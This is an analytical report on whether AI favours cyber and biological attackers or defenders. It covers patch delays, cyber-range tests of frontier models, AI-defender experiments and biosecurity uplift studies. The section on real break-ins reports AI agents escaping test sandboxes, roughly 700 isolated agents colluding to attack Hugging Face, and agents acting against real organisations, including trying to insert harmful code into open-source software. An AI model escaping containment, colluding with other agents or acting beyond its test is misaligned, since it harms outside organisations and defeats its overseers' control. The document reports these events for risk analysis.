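Delays begin before the customer has a patch to install. Before Glasswing, when the Zero Day Initiative reported flaws to the 13 firms, they fixed only 28% within 90 days. Even after someone catches attackers using a zero-day, it stays unpatched for a median of nine days and an average of 34, according to a 2026 study that Mosk cites.

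How soon a fix reaches users also depends on the type of product. In a report on the cost of maintaining cyber weapons, RAND found that minor software updates came every 20 days on average for mobile phones but every 178 days for industrial control systems, which run equipment such as pumps and power stations. If makers released fixes only in these updates, and the updates were evenly spaced, a finished fix would wait an average of 10 days for a phone and 89 days for a control system. The control system's owner might then have to stop a factory to install it.

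These delays are more harmful when attacks come faster. Suppose attackers are certain to use a flaw, and the first attack on a given customer comes an average of 30 days after publication. If the customer also takes an average of 30 days to install the patch, and each event has a constant daily chance of happening, the attack comes before the patch half the time. If AI cuts the attacker's average to three days, the attack comes first 91% of the time. The customer would have to install patches in an average of three days to bring that back to half, however quickly the maker had written them.

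The think tank CSIS reached a similar conclusion about the United States in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* (2026). It argued that finding flaws with AI helps defenders only when they can also quickly decide which ones matter and repair them. Otherwise, attackers will exploit flaws faster than defenders can install patches. CSIS wanted Congress to fund help for small businesses, open-source developers and local utilities.

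In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform attack and defence within months. The record patching that Martin described in September had brought no comparable rise in attacks. This fits Mosk's results and counts against the prediction that a surge in published flaws would immediately cause a surge in break-ins.

The evidence that defenders will stay ahead is weaker. Attackers had no access to Mythos Preview. The British government's AI Security Institute estimated that leading Chinese models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind American ones in this kind of work. If that gap held, a freely available model would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Mosk's data on attacks end on 28 October, so they mostly cover the defenders' head start.

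### A weakness with no quick patch

Defenders can find a flaw first and still need years to remove it. Suppose an AI company is testing an unreleased model, and the model finds a mathematical weakness in an encryption algorithm that much of the internet uses. The company warns the government, tells the public only that a weakness exists, and keeps its method secret.

No attacker knows how to use the weakness yet, but a software update cannot repair it because it lies in the mathematics of the algorithm. Users have to replace the algorithm, and both ends of a connection must support the new one before they can rely on it. Some older devices may never support it. A large technology company might finish the switch within a year, but a small one with old equipment would probably take much longer.

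Replacement also can't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as a simple inequality. Let s be how long information must stay secret, r how long replacement takes, and b how long it will be before an attacker can break the old system. Some information is at risk if

s + r > b

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for ten years, replacing the old system takes two, and attackers will be able to break it five years from now. Records sent just before the switch will become readable three years later, seven years too soon. Outsiders could not judge b while the company kept its method secret.

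Withholding the details would give defenders time, but the announcement might shorten that time because other researchers would learn that there is something to find. If a second company's model had already found the same weakness independently, the most advanced models might often find the same weaknesses, and a third laboratory could soon find this one too.

As with the hundred entrances that all run the same software, one weakness in the algorithm can affect everyone who relies on it. Finding that weakness first is therefore very valuable to defenders, but the benefit depends on how many of them replace the algorithm before an attacker finds the weakness too.

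### The missing measurements

The most useful missing figure is the share of flaws used by attackers that defenders already knew about. The Glasswing partners could help supply it from their unpublished lists of flaws. Whenever investigators discover a new zero-day attack, the software's maker could check whether the flaw was already on its list. If it usually was, defenders are finding the flaws that attackers use but fixing them too slowly. If it seldom was, attackers are finding different flaws, and the pool of flaws is probably still large.

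Researchers could also have models from several companies search the same program separately, count the flaws that more than one model finds, and estimate how many remain using the capture-recapture formula that biologists use to estimate fish populations. They would need to repeat the exercise with models that search in different ways, since similar models tend to find the same flaws, which would make the estimate too low.

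A longer period of data would also help. At four zero-days a month, the Glasswing firms would expect 48 in a year, and a fall to 24 would be hard to explain by chance. The fall would be most informative if it continued after attackers had models as good as Mythos Preview.

The largest gap is that Mosk had no data on whether customers installed the patches, so he couldn't say whether the software they use became safer. Researchers could find out how many organisations install a patch in time by comparing installation dates at hospitals, small firms and utilities with records of when attackers broke in.

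## How AI attackers fare against working defences

If many organisations take months to install patches, intruders will keep getting into some of them. The outcome then depends on whether anybody notices them in time to stop them. Bejtlich, Bianco and Lohn all attribute the defender's advantage to detection and response, but most tests of AI attackers leave both out. An AI that takes over an unmonitored simulated network has completed every step of the attack. That supports the view that attackers will win, but it doesn't test whether defenders would catch them along the way.

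### Networks with nobody watching

Researchers test AI attackers on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called The Last Ones, which imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), and AISI expected better results with more.

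The range had no active defenders, and Mythos Preview wasn't penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system. If a defender had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping each step, the chance of getting through 32 steps unnoticed would be 19%, and a success rate of 30% would fall to about 6%. An attacker who tried ten companies like this one would still have a 45% chance of taking over at least one.

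In later AISI tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also finished Cooling Tower, an industrial-systems range that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Both ranges were small, undefended networks, and the attacker started with access to them.

### A better-protected network

The "major step change" that the NCSC announced on 1 December 2026 refers to a result on a harder test. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to expose less to the internet and patch within hours.

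The test used a range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has separate systems for managing users in the corporate, management and research parts of the network. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic and software on each computer that blocks suspicious activity (endpoint protection). The models started with a connection to the network but no account on it, and had to gain administrative control of the research part.

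The designers of earlier ranges planted a route in. Zero Energy had no such route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), so the models had to find their own. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

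This is strong evidence that good configuration alone no longer stops the best models, but much weaker evidence about detection. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the network had automated endpoint protection but no security team, and that no person or AI responded to the intrusion. A router misconfiguration let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI had also turned off a built-in Windows protection because it didn't work well on the simulated machines. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse.

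Some of the test's limits may have made the model seem less capable than it is. AISI noted that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a person guiding the model might have improved the results.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. These times allow a rough estimate of how much a security team would have mattered. If detection took a median of 14 days, as Dropzone AI reported, an intruder who needed 15.4 hours would have a 97% chance of finishing before anyone noticed. The chance would be 2% against a team that noticed intruders after four hours on average and stopped them at once.

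The same model attacking the same network could therefore succeed nearly always or hardly ever, depending on who is monitoring it. Even a 2% chance of success may be worthwhile for an attacker, because at $168 a run each success would cost about $8,000 in computing.

### Contests between AI agents

The October 2025 study *Cybersecurity AI* tested AI attackers against AI defenders in 23 contests on Hack The Box, a training platform for hackers. In each contest, two teams received identical computers with security flaws. Each team had one agent to defend its own computer and another to attack its opponent's, and all the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.

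The contests produced 46 attack results and 46 defence results. *Cybersecurity AI* compared how often attackers got in with how often defenders met each of three increasingly strict standards. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two true rates were equal. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| What counted as success | Teams that succeeded, out of 46 | Rate | p-value against attack |
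|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: getting into the opponent's computer | 13 | 28.3% | – |
| Defence: patching at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% | 0.02 |
| Defence: also keeping every service running | 11 | 23.9% | 0.81 |
| Defence: also keeping the opponent out | 7 | 15.2% | 0.21 |

Defenders have a clear lead only if patching a flaw is enough to count as success. Of the 25 teams that patched a flaw, 14 failed to keep every service running. Defending agents often knocked services offline by changing settings that had nothing to do with the flaw, such as those for remote login, which shows how mistakes can do more harm in defence than in attack. Opponents still got into four of the other 11 teams' computers, because patching one flaw doesn't close the others.

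The study describes the stricter results as near-parity, but they are also consistent with a real advantage for either side. The margin of error for the second standard runs from a 22-point lead for attackers to a 14-point lead for defenders. A study would need more than a thousand teams to distinguish a true four-point gap from chance.

The comparison is also between different tasks. Attackers failed to get into 33 of the 46 computers, but only seven of those count as complete defences. The other 26 had no patch or had lost some service, and their attackers may simply have run out of time or ability. Twelve of the 23 contests were draws, most often because neither side captured anything. The researchers sometimes had to redirect agents that were stuck. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which developed the software that ran the agents.

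### When an AI defends the network

A newer experiment, reported in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), used larger networks and allowed much more time. The researchers ran an attacking agent on each network first without defenders, then with AI defenders present. The table shows the results when Claude Opus 4.6 was both attacker and defender.

| Network | Attacker alone | With AI defenders |
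|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | Captured 6 of 6 targets | 4 with one machine defended; none with all defended |
| 30 machines | Captured 20 of 30 targets | 18 to 21 with one machine defended; none with all defended |
| A technology company | Took over 11 machines in about 4 hours | Took over 6 machines in about 12 hours |
| A healthcare provider and a government agency | Took over both networks in about 48 hours | Took over nothing in about 7 hours |

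The first network shows coverage asymmetry. It had two web servers with the same flaw, and when the defender protected only one, the attacker got in through the other. Defending all six machines kept the attacker out completely, and a single agent with access to all of them could do this for $2.81.

On the 30-machine network, however, the defenders achieved their perfect score by blocking so much traffic that nobody, including legitimate users, could reach any server. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues counted this as complete prevention because they scored only what the attacker captured. It would have counted as a failure under the stricter standards in the October 2025 contests.

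The last two networks came from a company that runs exercises for governments and armed forces. In the exercise with the healthcare provider, the defender noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. The attacker spent another six hours trying to get back in. This is what the intruder's dilemma predicts. The defender had a map of the network, every administrator's password and a 30-minute head start, much as a real owner would know its own systems beforehand.

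At the technology company, the defender took about two hours to notice the attacker. It changed all users' passwords, which greatly slowed the attacker, but forgot the factory-set passwords on the monitoring system that was meant to expose intruders. The attacker got into that system, found a new administrator's password in its records and took control of the company's user accounts. The defender lost because of one oversight despite doing many things right, so coverage asymmetry can persist after an attacker is inside.

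Fast detection didn't guarantee a good defence either. A smaller model defending the technology company detected the attacker in about 20 minutes, six times as fast as Opus 4.6. But it left the important passwords unchanged, and four hours into the exercise it locked itself out of its computer. The attacker took control of 11 machines, as many as when there was no defender. The same small model lost nothing in the healthcare exercise, although it never detected the attacker. Most of the protection came from strong passwords and limits on repeated login attempts, which were in place before the exercise began.

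Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say defenders reduced the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%. That range leaves out the small model's defeat and most of the attempts to defend a single machine. They also ran each of the two large defended exercises only once per defending model, so luck may explain some of the differences.

The researchers had told the attacker to be stealthy, but it scanned and guessed passwords so noisily that it set off thousands of alerts. Bianco's expectation that agents leave many traces looks right for this model. A later model that could follow that instruction would be harder to detect.

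*Cybersecurity AI* shows that outages can erase a defender's apparent lead. A September 2026 experiment, *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, measured the effect of outages directly. It scored automated defenders in 134 simulated attacks, some of them with simulated users going about their work. Each defender received one penalty for the harm the attacker did and another for its own defensive actions. The defender that allowed the least harm also had the highest average penalty for its defensive actions. A variant of that defender did best overall, largely because its defensive actions were penalised less.

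These experiments suggest better prospects for defenders than the undefended ranges do, but the attacking models were fairly weak. Opus 4.6 completed half the steps of The Last Ones on average, and Sonnet 4 is even older. The models that solved Zero Energy are far more capable than either. Defenders can use newer models too, but the result of a contest between two Opus agents doesn't show how a contest between two GPT-6.2 agents would go.

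### Break-ins outside the laboratory

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to spy on organisations. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that works for the American government, calls this the first large-scale espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. Anthropic said that the group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them, and that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions.

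Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it traced the activity, closed the accounts and warned the organisations affected. Claude had hindered the attackers by reporting passwords that didn't work and "secrets" that were already public. Either those mistakes or the targets' defences could explain why most of the attempts failed.

The detection is encouraging, but the company that made it had supplied the attackers' tool and could see how they were using it. No supplier can monitor an attacker who runs an openly available model on private computers, so the victim would have to notice the intruder, which many victims fail to do.

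The next cases began as tests. Martin named Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as the companies whose models got into real systems in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as exposed credentials. The barrier around the test was usually the first defence to fail. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explained that testers had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

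AISI had a similar failure when it compared two ranges by running seven models on them, 122 runs in all. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes AISI's finding that in ten of those runs an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The worst was an attempt to slip harmful code into open-source software.

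The July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, needed more skill. According to Booz Allen Hamilton, an OpenAI model found previously unknown flaws, escaped from its test environment and entered Hugging Face's live network. The evaluator METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

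Constellation Research reported that Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to defend itself. A review of the incident pointed to poor visibility of what AI agents were doing. Companies that run AI agents may not yet be able to see what happens on their own networks, even when the agents are their own or their partners'. That visibility is supposed to be defenders' main advantage.

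Criminals have since begun to use agents more widely. In late November, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) covered attacks that used software built for authorised testing. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers exploited only known weaknesses, combining the software with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones.

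This qualifies the reassuring picture from September, when nobody had seen attacks rise along with patches, but doesn't overturn it, because some of these criminals may have been attacking already and only changed their tools. On 3 November, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not seen a rise in exploitation to match the number of flaws that software makers were finding. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, expected such a rise and blamed weaknesses that organisations had tolerated "for far too long".

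### Comparing the tests with real targets

A range without defenders exaggerates what an AI could do to a bank with a security team on duty all night, but it may exaggerate very little for a company where nobody reads the alerts. When the attacker in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* took over the technology company unopposed, it relied on default or reused passwords and exploited no software flaws. The models that escaped from tests in the summer mostly got in by similarly basic means.

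Zero Energy falls somewhere between these cases. Its settings were probably better than those of many real companies, but a well-run company would also have people responding to alarms. The test is therefore a serious warning for organisations that rely on good configuration and have little monitoring, but only weak evidence that an attack would succeed where defenders can detect an intruder within hours and have the authority to cut it off.

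The real cases are biased too. They leave out intrusions that nobody noticed, which makes AI attackers look noisier and easier to catch than they may be. Attacks that fail at the first firewall also seldom make the news, so the known break-ins show that AI agents can get into real organisations, but not how often they fail.

How well attackers do also depends on which models they can access. AISI tested models with the safeguards off, which an ordinary customer can't do. Most criminals have to use resold access or open models, which have been some months behind the leading ones. Defenders could use that time to improve their monitoring.

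### An experiment that could decide

The best test would run the same attack on the same network with different defences. Researchers could start with Zero Energy, correct the router's settings and add simulated staff who use the network all day. They could then assign each run at random to one of four defences: no response, a human security team, an AI defender, or people and AI together.

The attacker should lose its access when the defenders catch it, which would give it a reason to avoid detection. The defenders shouldn't know when an attack will come, and some shifts should contain no attack, so that false alarms count against the defenders. Researchers would record when the defenders first noticed the attack, when they stopped it, how long services were down and what each side spent.

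| Change to the test | Result that would support the attacker's advantage | Result that would support the defender's |
|---|---|---|
| Add a team that can respond | Most attacks still succeed | Only a few per cent succeed |
| Double the number of different barriers | Success falls slightly | Success falls steeply, for example from 30% to 9% |
| Require services to stay available | Defenders win only by causing long outages | Defenders win with little disruption |
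| Give both sides a newer model | Success rises | Success falls |

The example in the second row follows from Lohn's model, in which doubling the number of barriers squares the attacker's chance of success. The last row tests Garfinkel and Dafoe's idea that equal progress eventually favours defenders, although a single step up might not be enough to show this effect.

About 40 runs with each defence would usually be enough to tell a 50% success rate from a 20% one. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, the attacker would cost about $27,000 for all 160 runs. The human team would cost far more, since 40 attacks of 15.4 hours each would take 616 hours to watch, not counting any shifts without an attack.

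In April, AISI planned to add active monitoring and real-time incident response to its ranges. It has also run several of the most advanced models against a copy of its own systems, with the same detection and defences as the live version, and every model found weaknesses worth fixing.

Even a well-designed range couldn't show how many real organisations have defences like the ones in the experiment. Researchers could find out by carrying out authorised attacks on a random sample of companies, hospitals and councils, telling only a few managers in each beforehand. The most useful result would be the share of organisations that noticed and stopped the attacker before it reached its goal.

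## Whether the asymmetry is greater in biology

Pessimists about hostile AI need only one field where attack clearly beats defence, and they usually name biology. Most victims of computer attacks recover, but people might not recover from a disease that spread faster than they could respond, and the disease would leave machines unharmed. If defenders can keep up with attackers in biology, pessimists lose their best example.

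### How biology differs from software

An August 2025 RAND study by Casey Aveggio and colleagues described five asymmetries between attack and defence in biology, four of which favour attackers, as Stephen Turner recounts in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025). Pathogens multiply faster than people can develop and distribute vaccines. Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while defences cost billions. Attackers can choose among more than 1,500 known human pathogens, and if they fail they can try again. Defenders have the advantage only in resources, since they can raise money and do research openly while attackers have to hide.

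The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites this study as finding that attack currently has the advantage. The four-to-one count of asymmetries doesn't show how large each one is. The table compares biology with software.

| | Software | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing a weakness | Makers write a patch once and copy it for almost nothing | Makers develop and test a vaccine, then manufacture every dose |
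| Keeping an attack going | Usually takes more work, though worms spread by themselves | An infectious agent spreads by itself |
| Recovering | Owners can often restore machines from backups | Nobody can bring back the dead |
| Trying again | Often takes seconds | Takes physical work, materials and practice |
| Making a mistake | Seldom hurts the attacker | May infect the attacker |
| Stopping unknown attacks | Isolation and monitoring can help | Clean air and respirators can help |

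Repair times in biology and software differ less than they appear to. *The Defender's Advantage*, a newsletter article, reports that the first COVID-19 vaccines took 326 days to produce. Hospitals take even longer, on average, to install a software patch. The delay in producing a vaccine is much more dangerous, though, because the disease keeps spreading in the meantime.

Suppose 100 people have a new disease and total cases double every five days. After 100 days there would be about 105 million cases, and everyone in the world would have caught it well before day 326. If people slowed the spread so that cases doubled every 20 days, there would be about 3,200 cases after 100 days and 8 million after 326 days. In this example, slowing the spread helps more than having a vaccine in 100 days, which is the target of the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine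 funder. *The Defender's Advantage* adds that even a 100-day vaccine would be much less useful against a virus that changes quickly.

AI could shorten the wait for a vaccine, but perhaps not by much. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. Nearly all the remaining time went on testing, approval and manufacture, so an AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved only a few days.

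Defenders can't skip safety tests. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) points out that the need for safety limits defenders but not attackers. If a vaccine seriously harmed one person in 10,000, giving it to a billion people would harm 100,000. Such errors are a much more serious problem for defenders than for attackers, because most of those people would have been healthy.

Discovering a weakness is also less useful to defenders in biology than in software. A company that learns of a software flaw can usually write a patch, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that many viruses still have no cure. In Rescorla's terms, publishing the weakness could help attackers without giving defenders a patch to install.

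Attackers' mistakes can be harmful too. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* describes laboratory accidents as a persistent source of harm in legitimate research and illicit weapons programmes. The risk of accidents might deter some attackers, which would help defenders, but an accident with an infectious agent can also start an outbreak.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and followers, and it wanted to kill on a large scale. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, called it the only group to have tried this with biological agents. Its biological attempts failed, but it succeeded with a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, which it released on the Tokyo subway in 1995. That attack killed 13 people and injured more than 6,000, according to Fox News.

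Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led a study of the cult, thought hands-on skill explained much of the difference. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports his view that a trained person can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe, whereas biology requires "a hands-on feel". Specialists call this tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and can't easily write down. Stuxnet's makers needed the same sort of knowledge about centrifuges. Lawfare noted that the cult's secrecy and rigid hierarchy also hindered it.

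Aum is good evidence that money and intent were not enough in the 1990s. It is weaker evidence about how often such projects fail, because repeated failures by one group may share a cause and so are less informative than the same number of failures by separate groups.

The cult's history also supports the claim that attackers can fail and try again. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, concluded that repeated failures did not dissuade the cult. In *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Danzig, Sageman and Leighton credited its success with sarin largely to persistence. Police did not stop the cult in time, so it could keep learning by trial and error.

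In 2001 somebody posted anthrax to American journalists and politicians, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory. If so, one trained insider did more harm with a biological agent than a rich cult had. How much AI changes the danger therefore depends partly on how much of a specialist's skill it can give an amateur.

### How much AI helps

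By early 2025, one OpenAI model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). That result didn't show whether a beginner using the model could do the laboratory work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that resembled steps in virus research. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models with safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

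Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The AI group also tended to get further before failing. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

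Novices gained far more from AI on computer-based tasks than on hands-on ones. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised their accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Tacit knowledge is probably only part of the reason the two studies differ.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks with colleagues. One task required participants to make some choices at a computer before starting the practical work. The original analysis implied that 56 people in the AI group had chosen correctly and that only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed. The notebooks showed that only 29 had started their last attempt with a workable plan. That raises the success rate to 41% (12 of 29), so lack of practical skill may have been a smaller obstacle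 than it seemed.

The AI models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. Some participants with bad plans might have failed at the practical work anyway, so 41% is the most favourable reading. But it would be unwise to treat the 2025 result as a measure of what current models can do.

The formula for attack chains shows why better advice could matter even if practical skill doesn't improve. A beginner with a 70% chance of completing each step of a ten-step project has about a 3% chance of completing all ten. If AI raises the chance to 95% on five steps that depend mainly on advice, the overall chance rises to 13%. The beginner would still usually fail, mostly at the practical steps, but would be more than four times as likely to succeed.

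The AI Security Institute (AISI) has been more impressed by AI's help in the laboratory. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found models up to 90% better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot experiments. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the institute saying that novices with AI "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks". This is compatible with the trial, where a few novices succeeded with AI and a few without it. To know how much AI contributed, researchers need a similar group working without it.

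In its *System Card* (September 2026), Anthropic said it thought Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon. It did not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, though it was somewhat uncertain about this.

There is less evidence about experts because the main laboratory trials have tested novices, who may not know how to use the equipment or recognise a bad answer. Trained biologists have neither problem, so they might gain more from the same model. In written exercises they have generally done better with AI, although their best plans still had flaws.

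Automation could eventually reduce the need for practical skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn a plain-language request into an experiment and run the equipment. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare and restock its supplies, and deal with some breakdowns. The demonstrations did not involve living cells or test whether a novice could use the system for anything dangerous.

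More skill would not raise the danger in proportion, because an attacker also needs intent, materials and enough time to work unnoticed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI.

### Delay, detect, defend

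The biologist Kevin Esvelt doubts that vaccines can arrive in time and has proposed a plan that doesn't rely on them. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), he warned that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people might be able to obtain the information needed to cause a pandemic single-handedly. He proposed to delay that point, detect any outbreak early, and prevent nearly all infections.

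Delay means making dangerous work harder. Esvelt's proposals include screening orders for synthetic DNA and a treaty against research to identify viruses that could cause pandemics. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a similar idea from RAND, under which only legitimate scientists would keep access to the biological data most open to misuse.

AI companies can delay attackers by making their models refuse dangerous requests, but this also hinders defenders. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they stopped too many harmless requests. The model still refused work in fields such as virology that could serve either medicine or weapons. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026),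 biomedical organisations could apply for a version with looser safeguards. A vaccine researcher may have to wait for approval, while an attacker can use a somewhat weaker open model without needing any.

Detection has to work for diseases nobody has seen before. An ordinary test detects one known pathogen, but laboratories can also sequence all the genetic material in a sample and look for anything that is spreading. Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, proposed doing this with waste water from ten major international airports, backed up by nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers.

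The waste-water programme would sequence 145 billion short stretches of genetic code, called reads, a day. If only one read in ten billion came from a new pathogen, the laboratories would still see about 14 such reads daily. Patel and colleagues' summary gives no price, but at an assumed $1,000 per billion reads, the sequencing would cost about $53 million a year, excluding staff and sample collection.

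Physical defences would then have to slow the spread until a vaccine was ready. Patel and colleagues recommended stockpiling reusable respirators for all essential workers. These rubber masks with replaceable filters typically cost $20 to $80 each, so supplying 50 million workers would cost $1 billion to $4 billion, not counting spare filters and storage. The stockpile would be thousands of times as expensive as the pathogen in Turner's account, but a government could afford it, and the same masks would work against many airborne diseases.

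Respirators are like the compiler in Anderson's example, which removed a whole class of bugs at once, because the same respirator can protect against many airborne pathogens. An attacker who can choose among 1,500 pathogens gains less from the choice if most of the dangerous ones spread through the air.

The proposed masks also filter the air a person breathes out. If each mask lets through 10% of particles, and both an infected worker and a colleague wear one, only 1% of the particles get from one to the other. But if both take off their masks for the same 5% of the day, perhaps to eat lunch together, the colleague's total exposure is about six times as high.

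Cleaner air would give some protection at lunch. Patel and colleagues wanted vital workplaces to have equipment that cleans the air as effectively as replacing it 2.5 times an hour. In a room where ventilation already replaces the air once an hour, adding this equipment would cut the steady level of airborne particles by about 71%. Portable filters can do this, and Esvelt also favoured lamps that kill germs with far-ultraviolet light, which in 2022 appeared harmless to people. Before installing the lamps everywhere, governments would want good evidence from ordinary rooms that people occupy all day.

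Patel and colleagues concluded that such defences were plausible, even against very severe outbreaks. They deliberately assumed that officials would act quickly and most people would cooperate, so they tested whether the equipment could work rather than whether people would use it. They had made much less progress on defences against a pathogen that could survive and multiply in the environment. For that case they recommended building and testing prototype shelters and answering basic questions about protective suits. This is the strongest case for pessimists who argue that attack beats defence in some field, though nobody has shown that an attacker could make such a pathogen.

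For more ordinary airborne diseases, much depends on what governments buy in advance. A country that waits for the first cases before ordering respirators will compete with other countries for the same masks. To avoid this, it has to pay to buy and store equipment it may never use, and justify the expense to voters every year.

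## How the asymmetry enters estimates of AI risk

A government deciding how many respirators to store has to estimate how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do. Neither figure follows from the saying that an attacker needs only one success. Each asymmetry between attackers and defenders changes a different part of the estimate.

The basic method for estimating this kind of risk comes from nuclear engineering. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that broke a reactor accident into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on that study and a workshop with 22 experts, reported that there is no agreement yet on the best way to do the same for AI. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody has such a list for a general-purpose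 AI system.

### The four terms

For misuse, the average harm in a year is roughly

willing actors × attempts by each × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm from a success

The third term is itself a product, because an attempt succeeds only if the attacker passes every step. Suppose ten groups each make five attempts a year at an attack with ten steps, and have a 68% chance of passing each step. Each attempt then has about a 2% chance of success, so the fifty attempts produce an average of one success a year. If each success costs $100 million, the average yearly loss is also $100 million.

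*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends estimating the number of actors and the number of attempts separately, because AI can change them for different reasons. AI may lead more people to decide that an attack is worth trying, and it may also help each of them work faster.

The table starts from these ten groups and makes one change at a time.

| Change | Term it affects | Example | Average successes a year |
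|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 groups, 5 attempts each, 2% chance | 1 |
| Coverage asymmetry | Chance of success | Each attempt can fall back on a second, equally hard route | 2 |
| Focus asymmetry | Attempts | Full-time attackers make 8 attempts each | 1.6 |
| Error-cost asymmetry | Attempts | Failure costs so little that each group makes 10 attempts | 2 |
| Detection | Chance of success | Defenders stop one intruder in ten at each step | 0.35 |

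The table omits a second effect of focus asymmetry. A busy defender is slow to fix the weaknesses that the last attempt exposed, so the next attempt is as likely to succeed as the one before.

### Fifty attempts

Fifty attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of success, produce an average of one success a year. The chance of at least one success depends on whether the attempts are independent. If they are, it is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. If they all succeed or fail for the same reason, it is only 2%. The average is still one, because there is a 2% chance of fifty successes and a 98% chance of none.

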